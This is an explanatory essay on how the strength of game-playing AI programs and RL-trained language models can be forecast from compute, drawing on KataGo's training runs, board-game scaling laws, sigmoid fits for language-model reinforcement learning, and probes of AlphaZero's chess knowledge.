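*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version of the Go benchmark, which used a 9 by 9 board. Training ended when the network predicted 40% of the moves in a set of human games. This was a poor target, as the move-prediction results for AlphaGo Zero and ELF might suggest. *AIBench Training* (2020) reports a run that had reached only 34% after more than 96 hours. It was unclear from that figure whether the run needed another day or would never reach 40%.

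The second version compared the network with a known good checkpoint, which was more reliable than using the very small set of human games, according to CDRinfo. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* gives the later target as a 50% win rate against the checkpoint. Everyone therefore trained to the same strength, and the results differed only in how long that took.

In 2020 the chip company NVIDIA submitted results for one machine with eight GPUs and for a cluster of up to 224 such machines. VentureBeat's *Google claims its new TPUs are 2.7 times faster* reports another NVIDIA result, from 256 GPUs of the same type, in the same round:

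| GPUs | Time to the target | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 hours | 40 |
| 256 | 29.7 minutes | 127 |
| 1,792 | 17.07 minutes | 510 |

The largest cluster had 224 times as many GPUs as the single machine, but it produced a network of the same strength only 18 times as fast and used nearly 13 times as many GPU-hours. The last increase, from 256 GPUs to 1,792, saved less than 13 minutes and quadrupled the GPU-hours.

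Some of the loss comes from chips waiting, because Minigo has to finish a set number of games before each network update. Mattson and colleagues also explain that large clusters usually train on bigger batches, which can change how a network learns and increase the total computation it needs. NVIDIA's figures don't separate these two causes.

Further engineering helped only a little at this scale. By a later round, using the same type of GPU, NVIDIA had cut the GPU-hours on one machine by about 12% and the time on its largest cluster by 9%, to 15.47 minutes.

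Facebook used 74 times as many GPUs for ELF as Wu used for KataGo. Given the Minigo results, some of the gap in device-years may come from running so many at once. Wu's count of network evaluations isn't affected by idle chips, but it includes any extra games ELF needed because its GPUs were playing with slightly outdated networks.

Mattson and colleagues found that Minigo's training time varied considerably between runs with identical settings, even when they fixed the random seed. Computers working in parallel finish in a slightly different order each time, which changes the data and the arithmetic. MLPerf therefore required ten runs and averaged them after discarding the fastest and slowest. AlphaZero's runs could have differed in this way too, despite the agreement DeepMind reported between them.

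### Five months of ratings

Wu's third run lasted from December 2019 to June 2020. It began with 28 GPUs, moved to 36 on day 14 and to 46 on day 38. The computation so far can therefore be worked out for each of the ratings on KataGo's project page. The last column divides each gain by the number of times that the total computation had doubled since the previous row:

| Day | Blocks | GPU-days so far | Rating | Gain per doubling |
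|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 21 | −1,184 | |
| 1.75 | 10 | 49 | −280 | 740 |
| 7.5 | 15 | 210 | 512 | 377 |
| 15.5 | 20 | 446 | 959 | 411 |
| 38.5 | 20 | 1,279 | 1,293 | 220 |
| 64.5 | 40 | 2,475 | 1,510 | 228 |
| 117 | 40 | 4,890 | 1,687 | 180 |
| 145.5 | 40 | 6,201 | 1,690 | 9 |
| 157 | 40 | 6,730 | 1,919 | 1,940 |

From day 15.5 to day 117, KataGo's rating rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of its total compute, gaining roughly 200 points per doubling. Before that, it improved much faster. After day 117, it stopped improving for a month, then gained 229 points in less than two weeks.

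An observer could have drawn such a line early or late in the run. Here are the forecasts from two pairs of ratings:

| Forecast for | Actual rating | Line through days 1.75 and 7.5 | Line through days 15.5 and 38.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 15.5 | 959 | 922 | |
| Day 38.5 | 1,293 | 1,495 | |
| Day 117 | 1,687 | 2,225 | 1,718 |
| Day 145.5 | 1,690 | 2,354 | 1,793 |
| Day 157 | 1,919 | 2,399 | 1,819 |

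The early line works for about one doubling of computation and then overshoots, by more than 500 points on day 117. Extrapolating from AlphaGo Zero's first day and a half led to the same kind of error. The later line misses by only 31 points on day 117, after computation has nearly quadrupled. Extending the same two ratings in a straight line against GPU-days instead of their logarithm would have given about 2,740.

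Wu's decisions caused the two larger misses on the right. For the last 40 days he tried adding data from outside the run, with mixed results. Near the end he cut the learning rate by a factor of 3.5 and then by another factor of two. He attributes the large final gains to these cuts rather than the outside data. The line was about 100 points too high just before the cuts and about 100 too low after them. The gain at the end was the network's largest since the first month, yet a few days earlier, in the fifth month, an observer could easily have concluded that the method had reached its limit.

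The steady rate before day 117 also depended on a larger network. Wu rated all networks at 1,200 simulations per move, which take a 40-block network about twice as long as a 20-block one. He kept training a 20-block network on the new games, and its rating rose from 1,293 on day 38.5 to 1,529 on day 117, only 122 points per doubling of the run's computation.

On day 117 the 40-block network was 158 points ahead of the 20-block one at equal simulations. According to an estimate on the website for KataGo's later public run, doubling a network's speed is worth 150 to 250 points. With equal thinking time, the larger network would therefore have been about level with the smaller one or slightly weaker. After the final learning-rate cuts it led by 274 points, enough to be ahead at equal time too. A line fitted to ratings at equal simulations mixes the effects of more training and more computation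 per move, which formal scaling laws treat separately.

### The public run since 2020

In November 2020 Wu opened the training to volunteers, starting from the final networks of the five-month run. By April 2024 they had contributed 59.7 million games, according to an earlier copy of KataGo's website. By autumn 2026, 1,520 people had contributed a total of 106 million.

The pace of training has varied a good deal. Volunteers' computers played about 132,000 training games in one week of April 2024 and 408,000 in a week of autumn 2026. A single volunteer supplied 38% of the games in the later week. A forecast of KataGo's strength on a given date would therefore have to predict how much computing time a few volunteers will contribute.

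The site's ratings come from more than two million games between many different KataGo networks, so they should be less inflated than those on Leela Zero's public graph. The developers warn that some inflation may remain because KataGo plays only versions of itself. These games are also weak evidence of how KataGo performs against opponents trained to exploit its weaknesses, some of which have beaten superhuman versions of KataGo.

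A new network's rating is uncertain until the network has played enough games. In the forum thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, ez4u noticed that the top network's rating had fallen after it played more games. Wu, who posts as lightvector, explained that the site picks as strongest the network with the highest rating after subtracting two standard deviations, which makes it harder for a lucky new network to take first place.

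Changes in network design make it hard to tell whether strength in the public run still grows with the logarithm of compute. The developers moved to 60 blocks in January 2022, to a new 18-block design in 2023 and to a larger version of it in 2024. The 18-block design was about as strong as the 60-block network but faster to run. A chart that compares networks at equal simulations barely shows that improvement, and it overstates the gain from networks that are stronger but slower.

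Between April 2024 and autumn 2026, the number of games grew by 78%, or 0.83 doublings. At the 2020 run's rate of 180 to 230 points per doubling, that would add 150 to 190 points. A larger rise would not show that training had become more productive, because the developers also adopted networks that a contributor had trained with a new optimiser and additional data. A smaller rise would also be hard to interpret, because the run had started from a strong network and had already played tens of millions of games before April 2024.

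In August 2026 the project switched its self-play to transformers, the type of network used in language models, and one of them soon led the ratings. On 15 September the developers wrote on KataGo's website that training problems were probably making the transformers weaker than they should be. The developers were experimenting with fixes they expected to bring "free further improvements". If the fixes work, the ratings may jump again without a matching increase in compute.

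## Forecasting from small runs: scaling laws in board games, 2021 to 2026

The forecasts so far predicted a single run's later ratings from its early ones. A developer can also train many small networks first, or train on a smaller board, and use the results to predict a larger run before it starts. This requires a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates performance to compute, network size or data. Researchers had already fitted such formulas to language and image models when Jones (2021) applied the idea to AlphaZero's method in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*.

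### Hex on seven board sizes

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are the same on a board of any size, so the size sets the difficulty. Jones trained about 200 networks, ranging from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Training them all took about 500 GPU-hours, or 0.06 device-years.

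The runs produced 2,800 checkpoints, which played about 700 million games against one another. The best networks scored about evenly against MoHex, a program that can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones therefore set perfect play at zero Elo, which gives the scale a fixed point that Go ratings lack. Weaker players have negative ratings.

For each board, Jones took the highest rating that any checkpoint had reached with a given amount of compute. These best results form the compute frontier. It is flat at first, at the level of random play, then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute and becomes flat again at perfect play. One formula describes all seven boards, where *n* is the width of the board and *C* is the training compute in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic):

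$$R = \min\bigl(0,\ \max(570 - 270n,\ \ 510\log_{10}C - 430n - 4400)\bigr)$$

For a 9×9 board and 10¹⁵ operations, the formula gives a rating of −620, which predicts a score of about 3% against perfect play. The same coefficients give these values for four of the boards:

| Board | Rating of random play | Compute when ratings start to rise | Compute for perfect play | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
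| 3×3 | −240 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 3 |
| 5×5 | −780 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10¹² | 34 |
| 7×7 | −1,320 | 9 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 390 |
| 9×9 | −1,860 | 4 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 4,400 |

On the rising part, ten times as much compute adds about 500 Elo points, whatever the size of the board. Each extra row and column multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. (The paper's text says that the gap between random and perfect play grows by 500 points per board size, but its coefficients give 270. The smaller figure fits better with the gap of about 2,000 points that the paper reports for the 9×9 board.)

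Jones did not know beforehand whether the ratings would jump when a network reached some key insight. They did not, although Jones warns that this could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. The frontier still looks abrupt on an ordinary time axis. On the 9×9 board, the best agent halfway between random and perfect play needs only about 1/67 of the compute for perfect play.

### Predicting a larger board

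Jones also fitted the formula to the smaller boards alone and compared its predictions with the results on larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and the error shrank exponentially as more small boards were included in the fit. The paper charts this error as remaining variance and doesn't convert it into Elo points in the text, so it is hard to say how far off a predicted milestone would be.

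This is a stricter test than fitting a curve to finished results, because the formula had to predict data it had not been fitted to. But Jones chose the formula's shape after trying several on the completed frontiers. Someone who had seen only the 3×3 and 4×4 boards might have picked a worse shape.

The coefficients also depend on how the ratings are measured. To check the Elo system, Jones rated every agent again using only its games against one top player. The frontiers had the same form but were noisier, and the slope rose from 510 to 600 points per tenfold increase in compute. With these coefficients, each extra row and column multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by 9.6 instead of 7.

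A small difference like this grows when the formula is extended to larger boards. Training to perfect play on a 9×9 board took a little under three hours on one graphics card. If time grows in proportion to compute, an 11×11 board would take about six days by the first set of coefficients and nearly twelve by the second. It would also be hard to tell which forecast was right, because MoHex can't play perfectly on a board that large.

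### Trading training for search

A program can also gain strength by searching more during a game. Jones tested 9×9 checkpoints with searches of 1 to 512 positions per move and found that an agent trained with ten times as much compute needs about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well. This holds until the search is down to a single position.

Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training and was surprised that the two could replace each other so easily. Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play in all of them.

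The exchange rate implies that doubling the search adds about 130 points on the rising part of the frontier. Facebook's team measured 200 points for ELF OpenGo, so the rate probably differs between games or programs. A forecast of when a program will pass a milestone must state how much search the program will use. If a Hex agent is 500 points short of its target, its developer can train with ten times the compute or allow fifteen times the search, and the extra search takes effect immediately.

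### Power laws in Connect Four and Pentago

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) repeated the exercise with two other games. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a vertical grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five marbles, and players end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. A Connect Four player has at most seven possible moves per turn, while a Pentago player can have 288.

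They trained networks of many sizes, six times each from different random starts, and rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents. In both games, ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of network size and with that of compute.

They then showed that a straight line of this kind is equivalent to a power law. If *γ* is a player's strength on Felten's ExpElo scale, where only the ratio between two players' strengths matters, the Elo rating is *R* = 400 log₁₀ *γ*.

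Suppose that a rating rises by *c* points whenever compute grows tenfold, so that *R* = *c* log₁₀ *C*, apart from a constant that affects no prediction. Setting the two expressions for *R* equal and dividing by 400 gives

$$\log_{10}\gamma = \frac{c}{400}\log_{10}C \quad\Rightarrow\quad \gamma \propto C^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{c}{400}$$

If both players lie on the frontier, their expected scores then depend only on the ratio of their compute:

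$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (C_B/C_A)^{\alpha}}$$

The exponent *α* measures how much strength extra compute buys. Neumann and Gros worked out the Hex exponent from Jones's results and measured the others themselves:

| Game | Exponent for compute | Elo points per tenfold compute | Elo points per doubling | Score against an agent with half the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1.3 | 510 | 154 | 71% |
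| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 66 | 59% |
| Oware | 0.37 | 148 | 45 | 56% |

The Oware figure (for a traditional African game of sowing and capturing seeds) is less reliable, because the largest networks did not train properly.

Connect Four and Pentago have the same exponent although they are very different games. Neumann and Gros suggest that games may fall into classes that share an exponent, but two matching games are weak evidence, and Hex and Oware don't match them. Neumann and Gros couldn't explain why the Hex exponent is so much higher. The cause might be the game itself, or that Jones varied the depth of the networks as well as their width.

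Jones had noticed that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins roughly two-thirds of the time, and credits Paul Christiano with a toy model that would explain it. Each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute, and the player with the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent then has exactly a two-thirds chance of winning, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. None of the measured exponents is very close to 1, so the model does not seem to describe these games in general.

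For comparison, KataGo gained roughly 200 points per doubling for much of its five-month run, which would correspond to an exponent of about 1.7. An exponent measured in one game is therefore a poor basis for forecasting progress in another.

### A forecast from the published coefficients

Suppose that a developer's best Connect Four agent is 400 Elo points behind a target program, so it scores 9% against it. To draw level, its strength has to grow tenfold. With an exponent of 0.55, compute has to grow by a factor of

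$$10^{1/0.55} \approx 66$$

The developer also has to decide how large the new network should be. For networks trained until they stopped improving, Neumann and Gros found that strength grows with the number of parameters *N* (the adjustable weights) to the power 0.88. If strength grows as *N* to the power 0.88 and as *C* to the power 0.55, the best network size for a given budget must grow as

$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.55/0.88} \approx C^{0.62}$$

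The sizes of the best agents at each level of compute followed this prediction closely. With 66 times the compute, the network should have about 13 times as many parameters. Each evaluation then takes about 13 times as much compute, which leaves enough to play about five times as many games.

The forecast depends heavily on the exponent. With the Hex exponent, closing the same 400-point gap would take only six times the compute. A developer who used the exponent from the wrong game would have misjudged the compute budget by a factor of eleven.

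The forecast also fails if perfect play is less than 400 points away. Connect Four ratings followed the straight line until they reached perfect play, then stopped rising, so a forecaster could not have predicted the limit from the earlier ratings. The researchers knew where it was because they had a program that solves the game. No such program exists for Go on a full-sized board, so a forecaster would have to guess when ratings will level off.

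To check that their ratings weren't inflated, Neumann and Gros also rated their agents only against versions of the solver weakened by varying amounts. The exponent for network size was almost the same.

### The frontier and a single run

The formulas describe the frontier, which is the best result at each level of compute, and no single run produces all of those results. A small network reaches the frontier early in training and then levels off. A large network is worse than the small one at first, because each of its games takes more computation, and it reaches the frontier later.

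The rating curve of one run therefore lies on or below the frontier. It has to rise faster than the frontier to reach it, and afterwards it falls behind. A forecaster who extrapolated from the early slope would overestimate the run's later ratings, which may partly explain why early extrapolations of AlphaGo Zero overshot by so much. The frontier's slope would be a better guide to what a developer could gain from larger networks than to the final rating of a run with a fixed network.

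Luck in the random starts does not seem to matter much. When Neumann and Gros averaged the ratings over the six runs for each network size, the frontier had a similar slope. The formula can therefore predict the rating of a single run of the right size when it reaches the frontier, not only that of the luckiest of several runs.

Early checkpoints can also lead a developer to underestimate the benefit of a larger network. Early in training, rating already rose linearly with the logarithm of network size, but less steeply than at the end.

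Neumann and Gros also placed AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero on their chart of network size against training compute. Both were far below the line for Connect Four and Pentago. If that line applied to Go, chess and shogi, DeepMind could have reached a higher rating with the same compute by using networks up to a hundred times larger. They point to the long flat tails of DeepMind's training curves as a possible sign that the networks were too small, because a run that follows their formula should stop well before its curve levels off.

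This comparison uses network size and compute and doesn't fit a formula to the ratings from DeepMind's Go runs. The small agents used a simpler type of network, and the games differ greatly in size. The Oware results imply a much smaller shortfall in the size of DeepMind's networks. DeepMind had a good reason to prefer smaller networks, since they allow more search in the same thinking time, as KataGo's 20-block network did.

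But if the suggestion is even partly right, the slow progress late in AlphaGo Zero's forty-day run reflects DeepMind's choice of network as well as the difficulty of improving at Go.

### Common positions and larger networks that play worse

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, tried to explain these regularities by how often each position occurs. They ranked the positions in AlphaZero's games from most to least common. A position's frequency was roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank raised to a power between about 0.75 and 1.05, depending on the game. Word frequencies in ordinary text follow the same pattern, called Zipf's law.

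The game's branching explains most of the relationship between a position's frequency and its rank. In an imaginary game with seven possible moves every turn, all chosen at random, the opening position occurs in every game. Each of the seven positions after the first move occurs in one game in seven, and each of the 49 positions after the second move occurs in one game in 49. Each turn has about seven times as many positions as the last, and each position is a seventh as common, so frequency is roughly inversely proportional to rank. On a log-log plot this produces a staircase, which real rules and uneven choices smooth into a line.

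In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed that a language model learns separate skills in order of how often they are useful, and that a larger model has room for more of them. If these frequencies follow Zipf's law, performance follows a power law in model size. The AlphaZero results partly support this idea. The networks predicted the outcome of a game best in the most common positions and steadily worse in rarer ones, and larger networks had lower errors.

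This is surprising because the most common positions come early in the game and are the hardest to evaluate. A conventional solver took exponentially less time on rarer positions. The networks had learned the hard positions better because they saw them more often.

The researchers also varied how much randomness trained Connect Four agents used when choosing moves. This changed both how often rare positions came up and the exponent for network size. Over the range where this happened, the agents chose good moves equally reliably. The researchers conclude that the frequency of positions directly affects the scaling law. But the relation was curved, whereas the theory for language models predicts a straight line. They say there is still no full theory connecting position frequencies to Elo ratings.

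The paper also examines Oware and checkers, where the scaling law failed. In both games, ratings rose with network size, peaked at medium-sized networks, and then fell. Oware agents trained with other settings became stronger than the medium-sized networks, so those networks had not reached perfect play.

In 2022, Neumann and Gros suspected that the failure came from how their program represented the Oware board as input. They had seen the same failure in a toy problem, where it disappeared once they added promotion matches like those in AlphaGo Zero. The 2024 paper instead attributes the failure to the rules. Players of Oware and checkers remove pieces until few are left, so many games pass through the same nearly empty boards, and these positions are unusually common in the training data. For example, two kings can stand on a checkers board in only 992 ways.

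In Oware, larger networks were better at judging late positions but worse at judging early ones. The gain is worth less than the loss, because a short search can solve most late positions anyway. The largest network improved on early positions at first, then got worse at them. Neumann and Gros suggest that the network forgets what it learned about openings but not endgames, because the correct evaluation of an opening keeps changing as the players improve, while an endgame's result hardly changes.

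That mechanism is still a hypothesis. Removing the late positions from the training data did not fix the problem in Oware, and the evidence from checkers is less clear. Go and chess games don't usually end on nearly empty boards, so the same failure may not occur in them.

A forecaster who fitted a line to the ratings of the smaller Oware networks would have wrongly predicted that the largest would be the strongest. Nothing in those ratings suggested that the trend would reverse. The forecaster might have anticipated the reversal by counting the positions in the smaller networks' games, because the unusual number of endgame positions would have been visible before anyone trained a large network.

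### Sigmoid curves for language models

By 2025, developers were training language models with large-scale reinforcement learning. The model answers mathematics or programming problems, an automatic checker marks the answers, and training makes correct answers more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the early part of such a run predicts the rest, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments.

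They measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 mathematics problems held back from training, and fitted this curve:

$$S(C) = S_0 + \frac{A - S_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*S*₀ is the starting score and *A* is the ceiling the run approaches. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets the steepness. If *B* is 2, the model has made 80% of its gain at twice *C*<sub>mid</sub> and 94% at four times.

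When the starting score is zero and the ceiling is 100%, this formula is the same as the one for a board-game agent's expected score against a fixed opponent, with *C*<sub>mid</sub> in place of the opponent's compute and *B* in place of the exponent *α*. A fixed set of problems therefore works much like a fixed opponent, and scores on it follow the same S-shaped curve as a steadily improving Go program's scores against a champion.

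In the main test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours. The later scores stayed close to the forecast and levelled off near 0.65, compared with a fitted ceiling of 0.645.

The paper also gives an error margin of 0.02 for the ceiling, but this measures how much the fitted value varied across three separate training runs with the same method.

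The choice of formula mattered more than either error. A power law fitted to almost the same data predicted a ceiling of 1.0, or every problem solved. When the team left out more of the early results, the power law predicted 0.74, while the sigmoid still predicted 0.645. The power law gave the right ceiling only when the team fitted it to data from late in the run.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, show that early data may not reveal which formula to use. They trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, one on mathematics and the other on mathematics and programming. They fitted a sigmoid and a straight line in log compute to the first 200 training steps, then extended both runs to step 350. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps extremely well and were often almost impossible to tell apart.

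After step 200, the scores of the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The other model's scores began to level off, and the sigmoid predicted its later scores better on several tests. AlphaGo Zero's two milestones also leave it unclear whether a straight line or a sigmoid fits better.

In both runs, the forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but less reliable for programming and planning. Khatri and colleagues had fitted their curves to problems of the same kind as the training problems, which is the easier case.

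These tests look only a short way ahead:

| Run | Fitted up to | Extended to | Doublings of compute predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours | 1 |
| Khatri and colleagues, larger model | 16,000 GPU-hours | 45,000 GPU-hours | 1.5 |
| Cheng and colleagues, both runs | step 200 | step 350 | just under 1 |

A line fitted to KataGo's early ratings also stayed accurate for about one doubling before it overshot. A forecast from hour 36 of AlphaGo Zero's training to day 40 had to cover 4.7 doublings of training time. The language-model results therefore don't show that a similar forecast would have worked for AlphaGo Zero.

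### Stable methods and unknown ceilings

The success of the 100,000-hour forecast also depended on the training method, which Khatri and colleagues assembled from techniques they had tested in shorter runs. Their original method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of the model's answers exceeded the length limit. A curve fitted before that point would have predicted steady progress. They report that forecasts work for stable methods, but a developer may not discover that a method is unstable until a long run fails.

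The team also kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up. In AlphaZero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo, cuts to the learning rate probably caused some of the changes that were hardest to forecast. The language-model curves may be smooth partly because the settings were left alone. A developer of a Go program could do the same, but the final program would be somewhat weaker.

Early training results predicted later performance poorly in both fields. Khatri and colleagues usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because scores rose unusually fast during that period. They also found that larger batches and longer answers slowed progress at first but raised the level at which scores eventually plateaued. Similarly, some techniques had looked less useful in Wu's short KataGo runs than they really were.

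The greatest difference from Hex and Connect Four is that nobody knows a language model's ceiling in advance. The ceiling also depends on more than the model and the problems. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A forecaster who had fitted a curve to the lower-precision run would have correctly predicted its final result but underestimated what the same model could learn.

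An uncertain ceiling makes the date of a milestone near it very uncertain. Suppose a model starts at 0.30, *B* is 2, and the milestone is a score of 0.63 (all invented figures). With a ceiling of 0.645, the model reaches the milestone at 4.7 times *C*<sub>mid</sub>. If the ceiling is 0.02 higher, the model reaches it at 3.1 times *C*<sub>mid</sub>, a third sooner. If the ceiling is 0.02 lower, the model never reaches it.

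## Skills and weaknesses the rating did not show, 2018 to 2026

We can forecast a program's rating accurately and still not know what the program will be able to do. ELF OpenGo, for example, still misread ladders when it was already superhuman. Later, one group, mostly from DeepMind and Google, traced when AlphaZero learned particular ideas in chess. Another trained programs to exploit KataGo and found a weakness that amateurs can understand and avoid.

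### Openings that came and went

The 2017 AlphaZero preprint charts how often the program played each of the twelve most popular human chess openings during training. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero discovered all twelve by itself and played each frequently. It also beat Stockfish convincingly in matches that started from each opening. A change in its favourite opening may therefore have had little effect on its strength, and would hardly have shown in a rating curve.

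McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, followed these preferences more closely. They retrained AlphaZero several times from different random starts, for a million steps each, and examined the probability the network gave each move before any search. The untrained network gave White's 20 possible first moves equal probability, so the entropy (a measure of how widely the choice is spread) started at log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. By the end of training it averaged 2.86 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about seven moves.

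Human players' first moves, by contrast, became more varied over time. In recorded games from before 1800, White nearly always opened by advancing the king's pawn, and the entropy of the first move was 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century it had risen to 1.87 bits, equivalent to an even choice among three to four moves.

Some of AlphaZero's preferences were brief. After both sides had advanced their king's pawns, the network quickly learned two sensible moves for White, advancing the queen's pawn and bringing out a knight. It dropped the queen's pawn move almost as quickly as it had learned it.

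### How a probe looks for a concept

McGrath and colleagues also wanted to know when the network began to represent ideas that chess players use, such as king safety or a threat of checkmate. They took some of these concepts from Stockfish, which has a formula for each part of its evaluation, and wrote another 116 themselves, mostly for more specific features of a position.

To test for a concept, they showed a saved checkpoint up to 100,000 positions from human games and recorded the activity in one layer of the network, which is a list of 16,384 numbers. They then fitted a linear formula, called a probe, that predicts the concept's value from those numbers. A penalty made the probe use as few of them as possible. They scored most probes on 30,000 new positions with

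$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c - g)^2}{\sum (c - \bar{c})^2}$$

Here *c* is the concept's true value in a position, *g* is the probe's prediction and *c̄* is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The researchers repeated the test for each of the network's 20 layers and for checkpoints throughout training. They also ran the probes on the raw board and on the untrained network to tell what training had added.

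A high probe score means that the network contains the information in a simple form, but the network may not use it. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) add in the longer preprint of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, that a probe may be detecting something that accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself. A low score does not necessarily mean that the information is missing. Concepts about pawns often scored badly, perhaps because pawns are spread over many squares and the penalty discourages a probe from using all of those squares.

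### Half an hour of rapid learning

Many concepts became readable at around 32,000 steps. The next table combines the probe results with a second test, in which the researchers predicted the network's estimate of the result from a handful of concepts. The times assume the average pace of the chess run in the AlphaZero preprint, and the last row comes from that run:

| Training steps | Approximate time | What changed |
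|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 minutes | Material (the value of the pieces) and space began to influence the estimate |
| After 8,000 | 6 minutes | King safety, threats and mobility began to have a slight influence |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | 19 to 46 minutes | The network adopted common openings |
| 32,000 | 25 minutes | Many concepts became readable, and king safety and mobility began to matter much more |
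| 128,000 | 1 hour 40 minutes | Piece values settled near those in chess books |
| 300,000 | 4 hours | AlphaZero overtook Stockfish |

The change in openings was especially fast. Four popular replies to the king's pawn opening started with 20% of the probability, as expected if all 20 possible moves were equally likely. Between steps 25,000 and 60,000, their share grew to 80%. McGrath and colleagues compare this to the "phase transition" that other researchers had reported in language models. The interval is only 3.5% of a million-step run, so the change looks like a jump on a linear axis, but it looks much more gradual on a logarithmic axis, where the interval covers one and a quarter doublings.

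Strength was also rising fast at this stage. In 100-game matches between checkpoints, the step-32,000 checkpoint won every game against the step-16,000 checkpoint. The step-64,000 checkpoint scored 89% against the step-32,000 checkpoint, a lead of 363 Elo points. The next doubling of training steps added about 215 points, although the published wins, draws and losses for that match add up to only 80 games.

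Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, studied the games before he saw the other results. He thought the earliest of these checkpoints misjudged material, and the next one understood material but underestimated attacks on its king. By step 128,000 the program was much better at telling which attacks would succeed. An observer with only the ratings would have seen large gains that shrank with each doubling, but could not have told that the program would learn to judge material before it learned to judge attacks.

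A probe's score can also fall while the program improves. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its network's match with Stockfish's formula for threats first rose and then declined. Probes for human concepts miss anything that humans have no name for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games. The researchers extracted some of these as new concepts and tested whether four leading grandmasters could learn them.

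### What a second run would repeat

The researchers probed a second training run and found that the concepts developed in much the same way. One finished run would therefore have been a good guide to when the network would learn about material or king safety in the next run, even though the rating curve was not.

It would have been a poor guide to openings. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest chess openings, Black has two main replies that experts now consider about equally good. After a million steps, four runs gave them these probabilities:

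| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (the Berlin defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Two of the four runs strongly preferred one reply, and the other two strongly preferred the other. The preference formed early in training. Self-play probably reinforces a preference that arises by chance, because a network that favours one reply plays more games with it and learns more about the positions that follow. Since the replies are about equally good, the choice does not make the network weaker, so runs with nearly identical ratings can play quite differently.

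### Superhuman at how many simulations?

The same network can be well below the best humans with one amount of search and far above them with another. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, gives these estimates for a strong KataGo network from 2022, on a scale where the world's top player had 3,845 points:

| Simulations per move | Estimated rating | Comparison with humans |
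|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 2,738 | Weak professional |
| 8 | 3,063 | Among the top 500 |
| 512 | 4,500 | More than 600 points above the top player |

The superhuman threshold is estimated at about 128 simulations. The whole scale depends on the assumption that ELF OpenGo, with 80,000 simulations, would win at least 90% of its games against the best human, but its 20 to 0 record against professionals is statistically compatible with a win rate as low as 83%.

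The estimates for AlphaZero are less certain. A replica was 1,040 rating points stronger with 16,000 simulations per move than with 800, or about 240 points for each doubling of search. Wang and colleagues compared the 800-simulation version with two older programs, Pachi and GnuGo, and their estimates of its strength ranged from just below the world's best player to roughly the top 300.

They then tried a different route, through DeepMind's own programs to Lee Sedol:

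| Step | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero, from 800 to 16,000 simulations | +1,040 |
| From there to the three-day AlphaGo Zero | −70 |
| From there to AlphaGo Lee | −761 |
| From there to Lee Sedol | −240 |
| Total | −31 |

Lee Sedol's estimated rating is 31 Elo points below that of AlphaZero with 800 simulations, which would make the program slightly superhuman. But the last step in this chain of comparisons rests on a single five-game match, which AlphaGo Lee won 4 to 1. That result is compatible with a true win rate for AlphaGo Lee from 28% to 99%, or a rating difference from about −160 to +900 points. AlphaGo Lee also had two hours for those games, while the comparison assumes it played at one second per move.

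The third step depends on a rating of about 4,500 that the researchers took from DeepMind's chart for the three-day AlphaGo Zero. Uberdude estimated the same program at 4,350, which would make Lee Sedol 119 points stronger than AlphaZero instead of 31 points weaker.

This uncertainty affects when AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee on its Go training curve. DeepMind rated the checkpoints at one second per move, or about 16,000 simulations, and AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours in one run and 30 in the other. With the 800 simulations per move used in self-play, it would not have passed AlphaGo Lee, because by the same chain of ratings the fully trained program was still 209 points weaker at that setting.

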